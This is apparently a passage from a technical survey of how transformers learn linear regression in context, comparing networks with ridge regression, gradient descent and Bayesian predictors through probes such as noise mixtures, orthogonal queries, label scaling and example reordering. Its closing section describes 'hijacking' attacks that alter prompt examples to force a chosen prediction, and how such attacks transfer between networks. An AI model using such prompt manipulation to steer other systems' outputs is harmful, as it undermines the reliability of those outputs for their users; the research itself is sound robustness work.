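Linear attention layers are simple enough to reveal more of the mechanism. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained networks of one to seven linear attention layers on prompts with mixed noise levels. Each prompt had 20 examples with input dimension d = 10, and tasks were drawn from N(0, I). The noise standard deviation was either uniform between 0 and a maximum, or drawn from {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}.

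They proved that every layer's output is linear in the query, with a weight vector that can depend on the prompt in complicated ways. They then restricted the attention matrices to be diagonal, which leaves four numbers per layer. Two of these produce GD++, the variant of gradient descent described earlier. One transforms the inputs, and the other takes the gradient step. The remaining two depend on the noise.

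**Rescaling.** One number, ω, multiplies all the labels and the running prediction by 1 + ω·Σyᵢ², where the yᵢ are the labels as the earlier layers have left them. If ω is negative, noisier prompts get more shrinkage. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that a gradient step followed by this rescaling is enough for two noise levels, in the limit of long prompts with inputs scaled so that XᵀX approaches the identity. The optimal factor is then 1/(1 + σ²), while the network's factor is a straight line in σ², and a line can pass through any two points. For variances 0.25 and 4 the line is

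0.84 − 0.16σ²,

which gives the correct factors of 0.8 and 0.2. At a variance of 1 it gives 0.68 when the best factor is 0.5, and above 5.25 it becomes negative. A rule like this can be perfect on its training noise and fail badly on other noise.

**Step size.** The other learned number, ω′, adds to each input a term proportional to its label. If that change is small, the next gradient step behaves like an ordinary one whose size is multiplied by 1 + ω′R, where R is the sum of squared OLS residuals. A negative ω′ shortens the steps on noisy prompts, which has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

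The diagonal network also carries a second vector from layer to layer, which accumulates past gradients much as momentum does. The recovered algorithm is therefore a form of gradient descent whose steps depend on both the inputs and the labels.

Vladymyrov and colleagues compared the networks with three versions of ridge regression. The first used a single penalty tuned for each mixture. The second was adaptive ridge regression as defined above. The third added two parameters to the second, a cap on the estimated noise and a multiplier, both tuned to minimize the test loss. The table gives each method's loss minus that of ridge regression told the true noise level, so lower is better and zero would be perfect.

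| Method | σ up to 3 | σ up to 5 | σ up to 7 | σ in {1, 3} | σ in {1, 3, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ridge | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| Diagonal network, 7 layers | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
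| Full network, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

GD++ and constant ridge regression agree to three decimals in eight of the nine mixtures that Vladymyrov and colleagues tried, all except the one with σ up to 5. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that GD++ might be estimating a single noise variance for all the data. GD++ transforms its inputs without using the labels, so its prediction is linear in y, and no such predictor can do better than ridge regression with a constant penalty. Extra layers therefore cannot help once GD++ reaches that level.

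The gap between GD++ and the diagonal network is good evidence about mechanism because the networks differ only in two parameters, which let the labels affect the scaling and the step size. With σ up to 5, adding these parameters cuts the loss from 0.344 to 0.047. But this compares separately trained networks, so it does not show how much each parameter contributes within a single network.

Depth also matters. With one layer, all three kinds of network had nearly the same loss, because the running prediction starts at zero and rescaling zero does nothing. With two layers and σ up to 5, the diagonal network had a loss of 0.242, well below that of constant ridge regression, so it must already have been adapting to some extent. Vladymyrov and colleagues nevertheless describe two-layer networks as still modelling a single noise level, like GD++. The diagonal network's loss fell to 0.118 with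 three layers and 0.059 with four. By comparison, gradient descent took about 100 iterations to converge to adaptive ridge regression when used to estimate the noise and then the ridge solution.

None of the three baselines is the Bayes predictor for the mixture, which has the lowest possible average loss, so a network that beats tuned ridge regression can still have a higher average loss than the Bayes predictor. Vladymyrov and colleagues say the problem has "no obvious closed-form solution", but for two or three noise levels the weighted average derived above is an explicit formula. For uniform noise, an integral over σ replaces the sum. The full network's advantage was largest for σ in {1, 3}, where its loss was half that of tuned ridge regression. Knowing the possible noise levels also helps most in that case, and the ridge baselines do not use that knowledge. A comparison with the exact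 Bayes predictor would show how close the network came to the optimum.

Noise levels outside the training set could distinguish a Bayesian average from a general noise estimator. If training used only σ = 1 and σ = 3, the Bayes predictor can never shrink more than ridge regression with λ = 9. For an eigenvalue of 20, its shrinkage factor stays between 0.69 and 0.95, even at σ = 5, where the best factor is 0.44. Adaptive ridge regression would come close to 0.44 if it estimated the noise well. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that the diagonal network handled unseen noise levels better than the full network, although the full network was more accurate on the training levels. Poor performance on unseen noise could come from a Bayesian predictor for two levels or from a rule that extrapolates badly. Measuring the shrinkage factor at σ = 5 would help to tell these apart.

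### Noise that varies within a prompt

In these experiments, all the labels in a prompt have the same noise level. If each label instead has its own randomly drawn noise variance, the noise becomes heavy-tailed, so most labels are fairly accurate and a few are far off. Student's t-distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed noise, arises this way from a continuous range of variances.

If the noise terms are independent with mean zero and finite variance, only their variance affects the mean squared error of a predictor that is linear in the labels. Replacing Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise of the same variance therefore leaves the expected errors of OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent unchanged. If a network's error changes in response, its predictions cannot be linear in the labels.

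The Bayes predictor is harder to compute for heavy-tailed noise than for a shared noise level. If the variances were known, it would be a ridge regression in which example i has weight 1/σᵢ². Because they are unknown, it has to average such fits over all possible assignments of variances to examples. With two possible variances and 20 examples, there are more than a million assignments, so a small network that predicts well on such data is almost certainly using an approximation.

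Bayesian averages are easier to check when they have fewer terms, as in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), where the task changes partway through the prompt and each possible change point implies a different regression fit. The Bayesian method averages these fits, giving more weight to change points that explain the labels better, just as the mixture predictor does with noise levels. Over 5,000 test sequences, the error of a transformer with partial information about where the change could occur closely matched the error of this average. Transformers can therefore learn to approximate the results of Bayesian averaging over unknowns other than the noise level, though matching error curves don't show how they compute those results.

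## Fewer examples than dimensions

When a prompt has fewer examples than input dimensions, many weight vectors fit it equally well. For example, a noise-free prompt in two dimensions might contain only the input x = (1, 2) with label 5. The weight vectors (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) all fit this example, but for the query (2, −1) they predict 0, 10 and −2.5. The prediction therefore depends on which solution the learner arrives at. This test needs no special training data, because standard training already includes prompts of every length.

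### The smallest-norm solution

Every weight vector w is a sum u + v, where u lies in the span of the prompt's inputs (the set of all their weighted sums) and v is orthogonal to every input. Since Xv = 0, changing v does not change the fit. All exact fits share the same u. If u and u′ both fit exactly, their difference lies in the span and is orthogonal to every input, so it is zero. The squared norm of w is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², so the exact fit with the smallest norm has v = 0. In the example, this fit is (1, 2).

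Gradient descent from zero ends at this solution. Each step subtracts ηXᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights never leave the span. If they converge to an exact fit, it must be the one with v = 0. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, state this result and note that ridge regression has the same limit as λ goes to zero. To see why, rearrange the ridge equation (XᵀX + λI)ŵ = Xᵀy into

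ŵ = Xᵀ(y − Xŵ) / λ.

The ridge weights are thus a weighted sum of the inputs for every λ > 0. As λ approaches zero, their fit to the examples becomes exact, so they also approach the smallest-norm solution.

Short noise-free prompts therefore cannot separate OLS, converged gradient descent and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. The deeper networks of Akyürek and colleagues followed the smallest-norm solution on such prompts, a result consistent with all three predictors.

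The argument requires a start at zero. From a general start w₀, the weights after k steps are

wₖ = ŵ + (I − ηXᵀX)ᵏ(w₀ − ŵ),

where ŵ is the smallest-norm solution. The matrix I − ηXᵀX leaves directions orthogonal to the inputs unchanged, so whatever w₀ contains there stays forever. Started from (2, −1), gradient descent on the example converges to (3, 1) and predicts 5 for the query. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same leftover term and shows that it disappears when the descent minimizes the ridge objective instead, because the penalty shrinks it to zero.

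### Too few steps and noisy labels

Few-step gradient descent does differ from OLS here, most of all when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. The earlier calculation with separately tuned step sizes extends to shorter prompts. With r = n/d no greater than 1, the difference from OLS per dimension after k steps is

rᵏ⁺¹ / (1 + r + … + rᵏ).

| Prompt length | 1 step | 2 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
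|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = d/2 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| n = d | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| n = 2d | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |

These values are for large d, but they are close enough to compare with the network of Garg and colleagues. After 20 examples in 20 dimensions, OLS makes no error, so the network's error of 0.02 is also its squared difference from OLS. Twelve plain gradient steps would leave an error of about 0.08. The network has 12 layers, so one plain step per layer cannot explain its accuracy, even on standard prompts.

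Label noise separates OLS from ridge regression in the same range of prompt lengths. When n is below d − 1, noise adds σ²n/(d − n − 1) to the expected error of OLS. With σ² = 0.25 and 18 examples in 20 dimensions, noise adds 4.5 to an error of 2 from the directions the examples do not span, for a total of 6.5. Ridge regression with λ = 0.25 has a total error of about 3.5, so the two predictors differ by roughly 0.15 per dimension. In the setting of Raventós and colleagues, with twice as many examples as dimensions, the difference was below 0.004.

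Hastie and colleagues describe the resulting peak for large problems, where the error of OLS grows without limit as n approaches d. Garg and colleagues saw a peak of this kind when they trained a network without noise and tested it on labels with noise of variance 1. This is evidence against the network using ridge regression with a sizeable penalty.

### A query orthogonal to every input

The sharpest test in this regime is a query orthogonal to every input in the prompt. OLS, ridge regression and plain gradient descent from zero all predict exactly zero for such a query, whatever the penalty, step size or number of steps, because their weight vectors are linear combinations of the inputs.

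Preconditioned gradient descent can give a different prediction, because its fixed matrix can turn a vector in the span towards the query. The Bayes-optimal prediction depends on the prior, because the examples give direct evidence only about u and any connection between u and v must come from the prior. The prior N(0, τ²I) provides no such connection, so the prediction is zero. The prediction is also zero under any other rotation-invariant prior, such as one that spreads tasks evenly over a sphere. A prediction of zero is therefore not evidence for a Gaussian prior in particular.

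The prior does connect the two coordinates if the training pool holds the tasks (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and the prompt is x = (1, 0) with label 1. The first task fits the label exactly and the second misses by 2, so their relative weights are 1 and exp(−4/0.5) = 0.000335, which normalize to 0.99966 and 0.00034. The estimate is then 0.9993 in both coordinates.

| Predictor | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) |
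|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One plain gradient step, η = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One preconditioned step | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Finite-pool Bayes | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |

The preconditioned step uses a matrix with 0.16 in all four entries, which is the best fixed matrix for one-example prompts from this pool with standard Gaussian inputs. On the query (1, 0), OLS and the finite-pool predictor agree to within 0.001. On (0, 1) they differ by almost 1, because each task in the pool has two equal coordinates, so evidence about the first is also evidence about the second. If the label were −1, the finite-pool prediction would be −0.9993. Raw predictions could therefore cancel when averaged, so an experimenter should average their squares.

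Garg and colleagues ran this probe on networks trained with standard Gaussian tasks. The error was close to 1, which is the error from always predicting zero. In these tasks the true label of an orthogonal query is independent of the prompt, so nonzero predictions add their mean square to the error. An error of 1.01, for example, would mean predictions about a tenth the size of a typical label. Even a three-layer network with 0.2 million parameters had an error of 1.

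They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which for a linear predictor is its weight vector. At every prompt length, the gradient pointed almost exactly along u, the component of the task vector inside the span. Both results rule out a predictor that adds a large orthogonal component, but the Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution also adds none. The probe is therefore more informative under priors whose Bayes-optimal predictor does add one.

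### Sparse tasks and other priors

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers under a range of priors. The inputs were standard Gaussian and the labels noise-free, so the prior alone decided which solution was best on short prompts. Most networks had the same size as Garg and colleagues' main one. The linear families were:

| Family | Training tasks | Compared with |
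|---|---|---|
| Dense | N(0, I), d = 20 | OLS, which is Bayes-optimal |
| Skewed | Gaussian with variances proportional to 1/i², d = 20 | Exact Bayes predictor |
| Sparse | 3 nonzero Gaussian weights out of 20 | Lasso |
| Sign vectors | 20 weights, each 1 or −1 | The fit with the smallest maximum weight |
| Low rank | A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1, written as 100 weights | The fit with the smallest nuclear norm |
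| Gaussian mixture | First weight 3 or −3, the other nine from N(0, 1) | Exact Bayes predictor |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and keeping it small favours low-rank matrices.

Where the exact Bayes predictor was available, Panwar and colleagues compared its weights with those recovered from the network's predictions. The two were almost identical at every prompt length, both for skewed tasks and for the Gaussian mixture. For the mixture, the Bayes predictor averages two regression solutions, one for each possible value of the first weight. Suppose a single example has a first coordinate of 1, a squared length of 9 in the other coordinates and a label of 3. The Bayes estimate of the first weight is then 2.28, while OLS gives 0.30, so a network that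 matches the Bayes weights here is clearly not running OLS.

Panwar and colleagues then set the first coordinate of every input in the prompt to zero. A query along the first coordinate is now orthogonal to every example, as in the orthogonal-query probe. The prompt contains no information about the first weight, so the Bayes estimate of that weight is its prior mean. This mean is 0 if 3 and −3 are equally likely, and 3 × ⅔ − 3 × ⅓ = 1 if 3 has probability ⅔. The networks' implied weights were about 0 and 1 in these two cases. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero would have given 0 in both.

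Gradient descent that starts from the average training task would also pass this test, since it keeps the part of its starting point that is orthogonal to the examples. But it doesn't match the network on ordinary prompts. In the ⅔ mixture, after five examples in ten dimensions, its estimate of the first weight would average 2 when the true value is 3 and −1 when the true value is −3. The Bayes predictor has usually identified the right value by then, and the network's predictions followed the Bayes predictor's.

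**For sparse tasks**, the transformers clearly used the prior, but they were far from Bayes-optimal. Panwar and colleagues found errors close to those of Lasso. Garg and colleagues had earlier reported numbers for the same family:

| Predictor | Error after 5 examples | Error after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Exact Bayes predictor | 0 | 0 |

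The OLS row is the expected value 1 − n/d. The last row follows from counting equations and unknowns. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 weights out of 20. After four noise-free examples, a wrong choice would have to satisfy four equations with three unknowns, which has probability zero, so only the right choice fits the data and its weights are known exactly. Panwar and colleagues describe the exact predictor as apparently intractable and leave open whether Lasso comes close to it. On prompts of five examples, neither Lasso nor the transformer comes close.

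The gap is even larger when the task weights are sign vectors. The 2²⁰ possible tasks almost surely give 2²⁰ different labels for the same Gaussian input, so in exact arithmetic one example identifies the task. But the weights recovered from the network stayed close to OLS on short prompts and began to look like sign vectors only after about ten examples. The Bayes estimate is near zero only before the first example, although Panwar and colleagues suggest that it is also near zero on short prompts.

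The paper also compares networks with a numerical approximation to the Bayes predictor, for sign vectors with d = 8 and for 4 × 4 low-rank matrices. The errors agreed well, but the transformers were sometimes slightly better, so the approximation must have been imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. The exact average over sign vectors with d = 8 has only 256 terms, so it would have been easy to compute.

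A network that makes small numerical errors cannot use exact coincidences between labels, which may be part of the reason for the shortfall. A Bayes predictor that assumes some label noise might therefore describe these networks better. The sign vectors also form a very large training pool, and networks trained on such pools often depart from the finite-pool predictor.

### Mixtures of task families

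Panwar and colleagues also mixed families within one training set. A network trained on dense and sparse tasks performed about as well as OLS on dense prompts and about as well as Lasso on sparse prompts. The Bayes predictor behaves this way without a separate step for recognizing the family, because it averages over families as it does over noise levels. A network trained on dense, sparse and sign-vector tasks was slightly worse than the specialized networks on short prompts from the sparse and sign-vector families, but caught up before 20 examples.

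*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture of two task families, with weight vectors of either d/2 or d dimensions. The larger family can fit everything that the smaller one produces, yet the transformers consistently predicted according to the smaller family when it fit the prompt. Bayesian prediction explains this, because once a noise-free prompt has more than d/2 examples, the smaller family would almost never fit examples from the larger one by chance. With 15 examples in 20 dimensions, the Bayes predictor recovers a task from the smaller family exactly, while OLS over all 20 dimensions still has a quarter of the error of predicting zero.

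Such tests work best on short prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) proved in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that, under their assumptions, uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Once that uncertainty is small, the mixture predictor is nearly the same as the predictor for the right family.

Training did not always produce the mixture predictor. In Panwar and colleagues' first attempt with dense and sparse tasks, the network followed OLS on both. The labels had a variance of 20 for dense tasks and 3 for sparse tasks, so dense tasks dominated the loss. Scaling the labels to equal variance solved the problem, and so did raising the share of sparse tasks to 87%. With 87% sparse tasks, a network trained without a curriculum (a schedule that starts with easier problems) still followed OLS after 500,000 steps but had learned both families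 by 800,000.

They report another apparent failure that is consistent with Bayesian prediction. A network trained on dense tasks and sign vectors returned to OLS when they rescaled the labels of sign-vector prompts to variance 1. Rescaling changes the weights from ±1 to ±0.22, which no sign vector in training had. Only the Gaussian family could have produced these weights, so the exact Bayes predictor would also use OLS.

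The clearest shortfalls came from regressions on nonlinear functions of the input. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the Bayes-optimal predictor is OLS on the transformed inputs, which is easy to compute. For Haar wavelets, a family of step functions, the standard network's error after 32 examples was 0.18, while the Bayes predictor's was 0.07. A network with 24 layers also reached 0.07, so the standard network was too small. For random cosine features, networks did well with one or four input dimensions. With ten, they did much worse than the Bayes predictor and barely improved after about 15 examples.

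### Prompts whose task changes midway

A prompt can have more examples than dimensions overall but too few for the current task. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* used such prompts, each with 30 pairs and a change point where a second task replaced the first. The change point was drawn uniformly from 10 to 20 in training and was always 12 in testing.

If the last example of the old task is number k, the best prediction mₖ for the new task comes from ridge regression on the examples after k. The Bayesian average over change points, introduced earlier, is

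ŷ = Σₖ αₖmₖ, with αₖ proportional to πₖ p(labels | change after k),

where πₖ is the prior probability of k. The orthogonal-query probe cannot distinguish this average from ordinary ridge regression, because every mₖ is zero for an orthogonal query. The change itself can, since ridge regression on the whole prompt would fit a blend of the two tasks.

The study trained networks with different amounts of information about the change point, supplied through the position signals in the input. Three results bear on the choice of predictor:

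- The network that matched the Bayesian average, as mentioned earlier, received only the range 10 to 20. One that received no information recovered from the change in much the same way, since it could learn the range from its training data.
- A network that knew the exact change point in advance matched ridge regression on the current task's examples alone.
- When the new task was roughly the negative of the old one, a network with advance knowledge matched a Bayesian method that uses the old examples to predict the new task.

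The match with the Bayesian average is strong evidence that the network does not fit a single regression to all the examples. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian averaging, because 12 is one of 11 equally likely change points in training. The earlier bound for changed test prompts therefore applies with C = 11, so a network with low enough training loss had to agree with the Bayesian average.

The study also proved that a transformer can approximate the average as closely as desired, using more attention heads when there are more candidate change points. The proof assumes that the two tasks are independent, so it does not cover the third result, where the prior connects the new task to the old one. Immediately after the change, the prompt contains no examples of the new task, so ridge regression on that task alone would predict zero. The connection to the old task still allows a useful prediction.

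## Rescaled, reordered and corrupted examples

Most of the tests so far compare a network with a particular candidate, and the experimenter first has to choose that candidate's penalty, step size or number of steps. Some of a candidate's properties hold for any choice of these settings. An experimenter can test for them without tuning a baseline, by changing a prompt and comparing the network's predictions before and after.

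### Scaling the labels

OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all have the form ŵ = By introduced earlier. With the inputs fixed, doubling every label therefore doubles the prediction, and adding two sets of labels adds the corresponding predictions.

The finite-pool Bayes predictor generally fails this test. Take the pool from the orthogonal-query example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with noise variance 0.25 and a single example x = (1, 0) with label y. The two tasks get weights in the ratio 1 to e^(−8y), so for the query (1, 0) the prediction is

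(1 − e^(−8y)) / (1 + e^(−8y)).

| Predictor | y = 0.25 | y = 0.5 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Finite-pool Bayes | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |

Halving the label from 1 to 0.5 lowers the finite-pool prediction only to 0.964, because a label of 0.5 still fits the first task much better than the second. Reversing the label's sign would not reveal the difference, since this pool is symmetric and all four predictions change sign.

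With Gaussian noise of known variance σ², only Gaussian priors give predictions that are linear in the labels. For one example with x = 1 in one dimension, the posterior mean of the weight is y + σ² · d/dy log p(y), where p(y) is the overall density of labels. If this is linear in y, log p(y) is quadratic, so the labels are Gaussian and the prior must be too. Noise-adaptive predictors are also nonlinear in the labels, because they infer the noise level partly from the size of the labels.

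A predictor can pass a scaling test without being linear in the labels. One example is least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors. When every input is 1, its estimate is the median label, which doubles when the labels double. But the labels (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 0) both give 0, while their sum, (0, 3, 3), gives 3. A test of linearity therefore also needs to check that, with the inputs fixed, adding two sets of labels adds their predictions.

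Halving is a milder change than doubling. For Gaussian tasks with noisy labels, a halved prompt with n examples is at most 2ⁿ times as likely under the test distribution as in training, while the ratio for doubled prompts has no upper limit. The limit for halving is 4 with two examples but about 10¹² with 40, so a model may fail on long halved prompts only because the data are unfamiliar.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) ran the scaling test on transformers trained with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The predictions did not scale with the labels. The final normalization layer was part of the cause, because it fixes the size of the last hidden vector and so limits how large the output can be. Removing that limit did not restore the scaling.

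This result rules out OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent as exact descriptions of those networks, but it is consistent with Bayesian prediction. Under the training prior, every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so any average of the coefficients across tasks does too. The Bayes-optimal predictions would therefore also fall short of the labels as the labels grew.

### Changing the order of the examples

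The examples enter OLS, ridge regression and batch gradient descent only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. Both are sums over the examples, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Bayesian prediction doesn't depend on order either if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same examples is equally likely. When the task changes midway through a prompt, the examples are not exchangeable, and the best prediction depends on their order.

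One-pass stochastic gradient descent takes a step on each example in turn, so the order matters. In the earlier prompt with inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 3, and η = 0.1, it estimates w as 0.66 in the original order and 0.64 in reverse. For two examples in any dimension, the gap between the two orders is

η²(x₁·x₂)(y₂x₁ − y₁x₂).

The effect is therefore small for short steps and disappears when the inputs are orthogonal.

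A network whose predictions stay the same when its examples are reordered may still process them one at a time. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can update the ridge solution one example at a time, and this method reaches the same answer in any order. A linear attention layer without position signals or a mask passes the test by design, because it cannot detect the order. GPT-2-style networks can detect it because they have a causal mask, which lets each example influence only later ones, and learned position signals.

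When a network is trained on exchangeable data, the order test measures part of its error. Over many shuffles of a prompt's examples, the network's mean squared difference from the Bayes-optimal prediction equals the variance of its predictions plus the squared difference between their average and the Bayes-optimal prediction. The variance therefore cannot exceed the excess loss. The main network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02 after 20 noise-free examples, so its variance is at most 0.02. Any network with low excess loss must be nearly invariant to order, whichever method it uses.

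### Order effects in language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used the order of examples to argue against the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent. If showing a model some examples has exactly the same effect as updating its weights on them with some algorithm, then reordering the examples must affect the prompted model and the updated model identically. Order has no effect on batch gradient descent, but earlier studies had found that prompted language models are highly sensitive to it.

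Shen and colleagues tested order sensitivity on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using eight examples from AGNews, a news classification dataset. Across ten orders of the examples, the output probabilities varied more with prompting than with fine-tuning by gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a widely used variant. The comparisons with stochastic gradient descent and Adam matter because, as Shen and colleagues note, the gradient descent construction of Akyürek and colleagues handles examples one by one and so allows some order effects.

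The experiment is good evidence that prompting LLaMa-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent on a small regression model inside the network, which Akyürek's and von Oswald's groups had proposed. Shen and colleagues approximated that proposal by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models.

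Order sensitivity is as much evidence against exact OLS, exact ridge regression and Bayesian prediction with exchangeable data as it is against gradient descent. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, however, so its order can be informative for a Bayesian predictor.

*Order Matters* (2025) found that language models' average sensitivity to the order of the examples was 0.0197, compared with 0.0225 for the choice of examples. An order-invariant method would have an order sensitivity of zero. Some of the models' sensitivity to order may come from their architecture. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that models with a causal mask were more sensitive to order than prefix models, which let all the examples influence one another, and suggested that the mask is responsible.

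None of this applies directly to transformers trained on regression, whose training data are exchangeable. Shen and colleagues stress that a network trained only on regression prompts may learn differently from one trained on text.

### Linear attention outside its training range

The most detailed case for gradient descent comes from the linear attention networks of von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained a single layer on noise-free prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, then compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks they measured

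- the distance between the two predictions,
- the angle between their sensitivities, where a sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query, and
- the distance between the sensitivities.

Since these derivatives are the implied weights, the last two measures compare the fitted models directly. Agreement was excellent on all three.

They then compared the network's parameters with a set constructed by hand to perform one gradient step. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the two sets were nearly identical, and a layer using their average had the same loss as a layer using either set.

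Next, they drew the inputs from a wider or narrower range than in training, or multiplied the task vector by a constant. The second change scales the labels by the same constant, because they are noise-free. The layer's loss followed that of gradient descent in both tests, and also on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions.

Gradient descent itself does badly on wide inputs, which makes the match more informative. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the best step size is about 0.15, and the formulas give these expected errors:

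| Test prompts | One gradient step | Always predicting zero | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.65 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Task vector doubled | 6.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Input range doubled | 67 | 13.3 | 0 |

Doubling the task vector multiplies the squared error by four because the predictions are linear in the labels. Doubling the input range multiplies the eigenvalues of XᵀX by four, so gradient descent with a fixed step size overshoots. If a layer only matched the accuracy of gradient descent on ordinary prompts, there would be no reason to expect it to fail in the same way.

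Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged, but multiplying each update by 0.75 made both losses fall steadily over 50 repetitions. The largest eigenvalue for such prompts is around 13, so steps above about 0.15 are unstable. The tuned step lies right at that limit, which explains why smaller updates prevented the divergence.

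For one linear layer, these results strongly support each other because the output is a cubic polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and two polynomials that agree exactly throughout the training range agree everywhere. Deeper linear networks compute polynomials of much higher degree, so small discrepancies can grow quickly outside that range.

The deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely. A two-layer network that used the same layer twice outperformed plain gradient descent and closely followed GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs, even outside the training range. A five-layer network with separate parameters in each layer matched GD++ on ordinary prompts once each GD++ step had its own two tuned constants. But averaging the network's parameters with the constructed ones raised the loss, and the match weakened far from the training range. For networks of more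 than two layers, intermediate values were clipped to between −10 and 10 in both the network and the gradient descent baseline. Clipping limits the loss of both on extreme prompts, so agreement there is weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm.

The results hold only partly for standard transformers. A single softmax attention layer could not match one gradient step, and networks with softmax and normalization layers aligned with the construction less closely than linear ones.

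### Corrupting one example

Corrupting a single example can separate predictors that respond alike to scaling all the labels by the same factor. The table uses the earlier prompt, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3, and shows each predictor's estimate of w before and after a change to the first example.

| Predictor | Original | First input becomes 10 | First label becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
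| OLS | 1.40 | 0.15 | 3.20 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 3.05 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 1.05 | −13.44 | 2.40 |
| Finite-pool Bayes, pool {1, 2} | 1.12 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Both changes raise Xᵀy from 7 to 16, so one gradient step gives the same estimate for both. The OLS estimate falls when a large input has a small label, because that pair is strong evidence that w is small. The large input also makes gradient descent unstable, so two steps overshoot badly. The finite-pool estimate is always between 1 and 2.

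Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used this kind of corruption as a test in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They call it hijacking when an attacker replaces some of the prompt's examples to force a chosen prediction. If two predictors are the same, an attack built against one must work equally well on the other. They tested one-layer linear attention networks and GPT-2-style networks with 2 to 16 layers on noise-free Gaussian prompts with 40 examples and d = 20.

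They first proved that an attacker can force any prediction from the trained linear layer by changing a single example. In general the output of such a layer includes a term without labels and a term with squared labels. Both stay at zero during training from the starting point that Zhang and colleagues analysed, which leaves

ŷ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)ᵀWx / n

for some matrix W. Changing y₁ by δ moves the prediction by δ·x₁ᵀWx/n. Unless x₁ᵀWx happens to be zero, some δ reaches the target. The attacker can also keep the label, if it is not zero, and solve for the input. The proof covers every moment of training.

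The required changes can be large. For these prompts, the best gradient step has η = 1/61, and a typical label is about 4.5 in size. To move the prediction by that much, the attacker must change a typical example's label by about 61. Changing the input instead takes a smaller change. If the input points in the direction of the query and its label is of typical size, a length of about 14 is enough, roughly three times the usual length.

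OLS is also vulnerable to such attacks, since any predictor of the form ŵ = By changes in proportion to any change in a label. A successful attack therefore does not show which predictor the transformer implements. A more informative test is whether the same altered examples steer a different predictor to the same target.

### Which attacks transfer

Anwar and colleagues set the attacker's target to a weighted average of two labels for the query, the correct one and one from a task orthogonal to the true task. The weight on the wrong label, α, ranged from 0 to 1. For GPT-2-style networks and OLS, they found the altered examples by gradient descent on the distance between the prediction and the target. To test whether these attacks transferred, they altered three inputs or seven labels per prompt.

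| Attack built against | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer linear attention, by formula | Trained linear layers | Predictions almost exactly on target |
| One-layer linear attention, by formula | GPT-2-style networks of several depths | Large errors, but predictions far from the target |
| GPT-2-style, 3 or 6 layers | Same depth, different random seed | Good transfer |
| GPT-2-style, larger | Same depth, different random seed | Worse transfer as depth increases |
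| GPT-2-style, small or medium | Other small or medium depths | Better transfer than for large networks |
| GPT-2-style, large | Other depths | Poor transfer |
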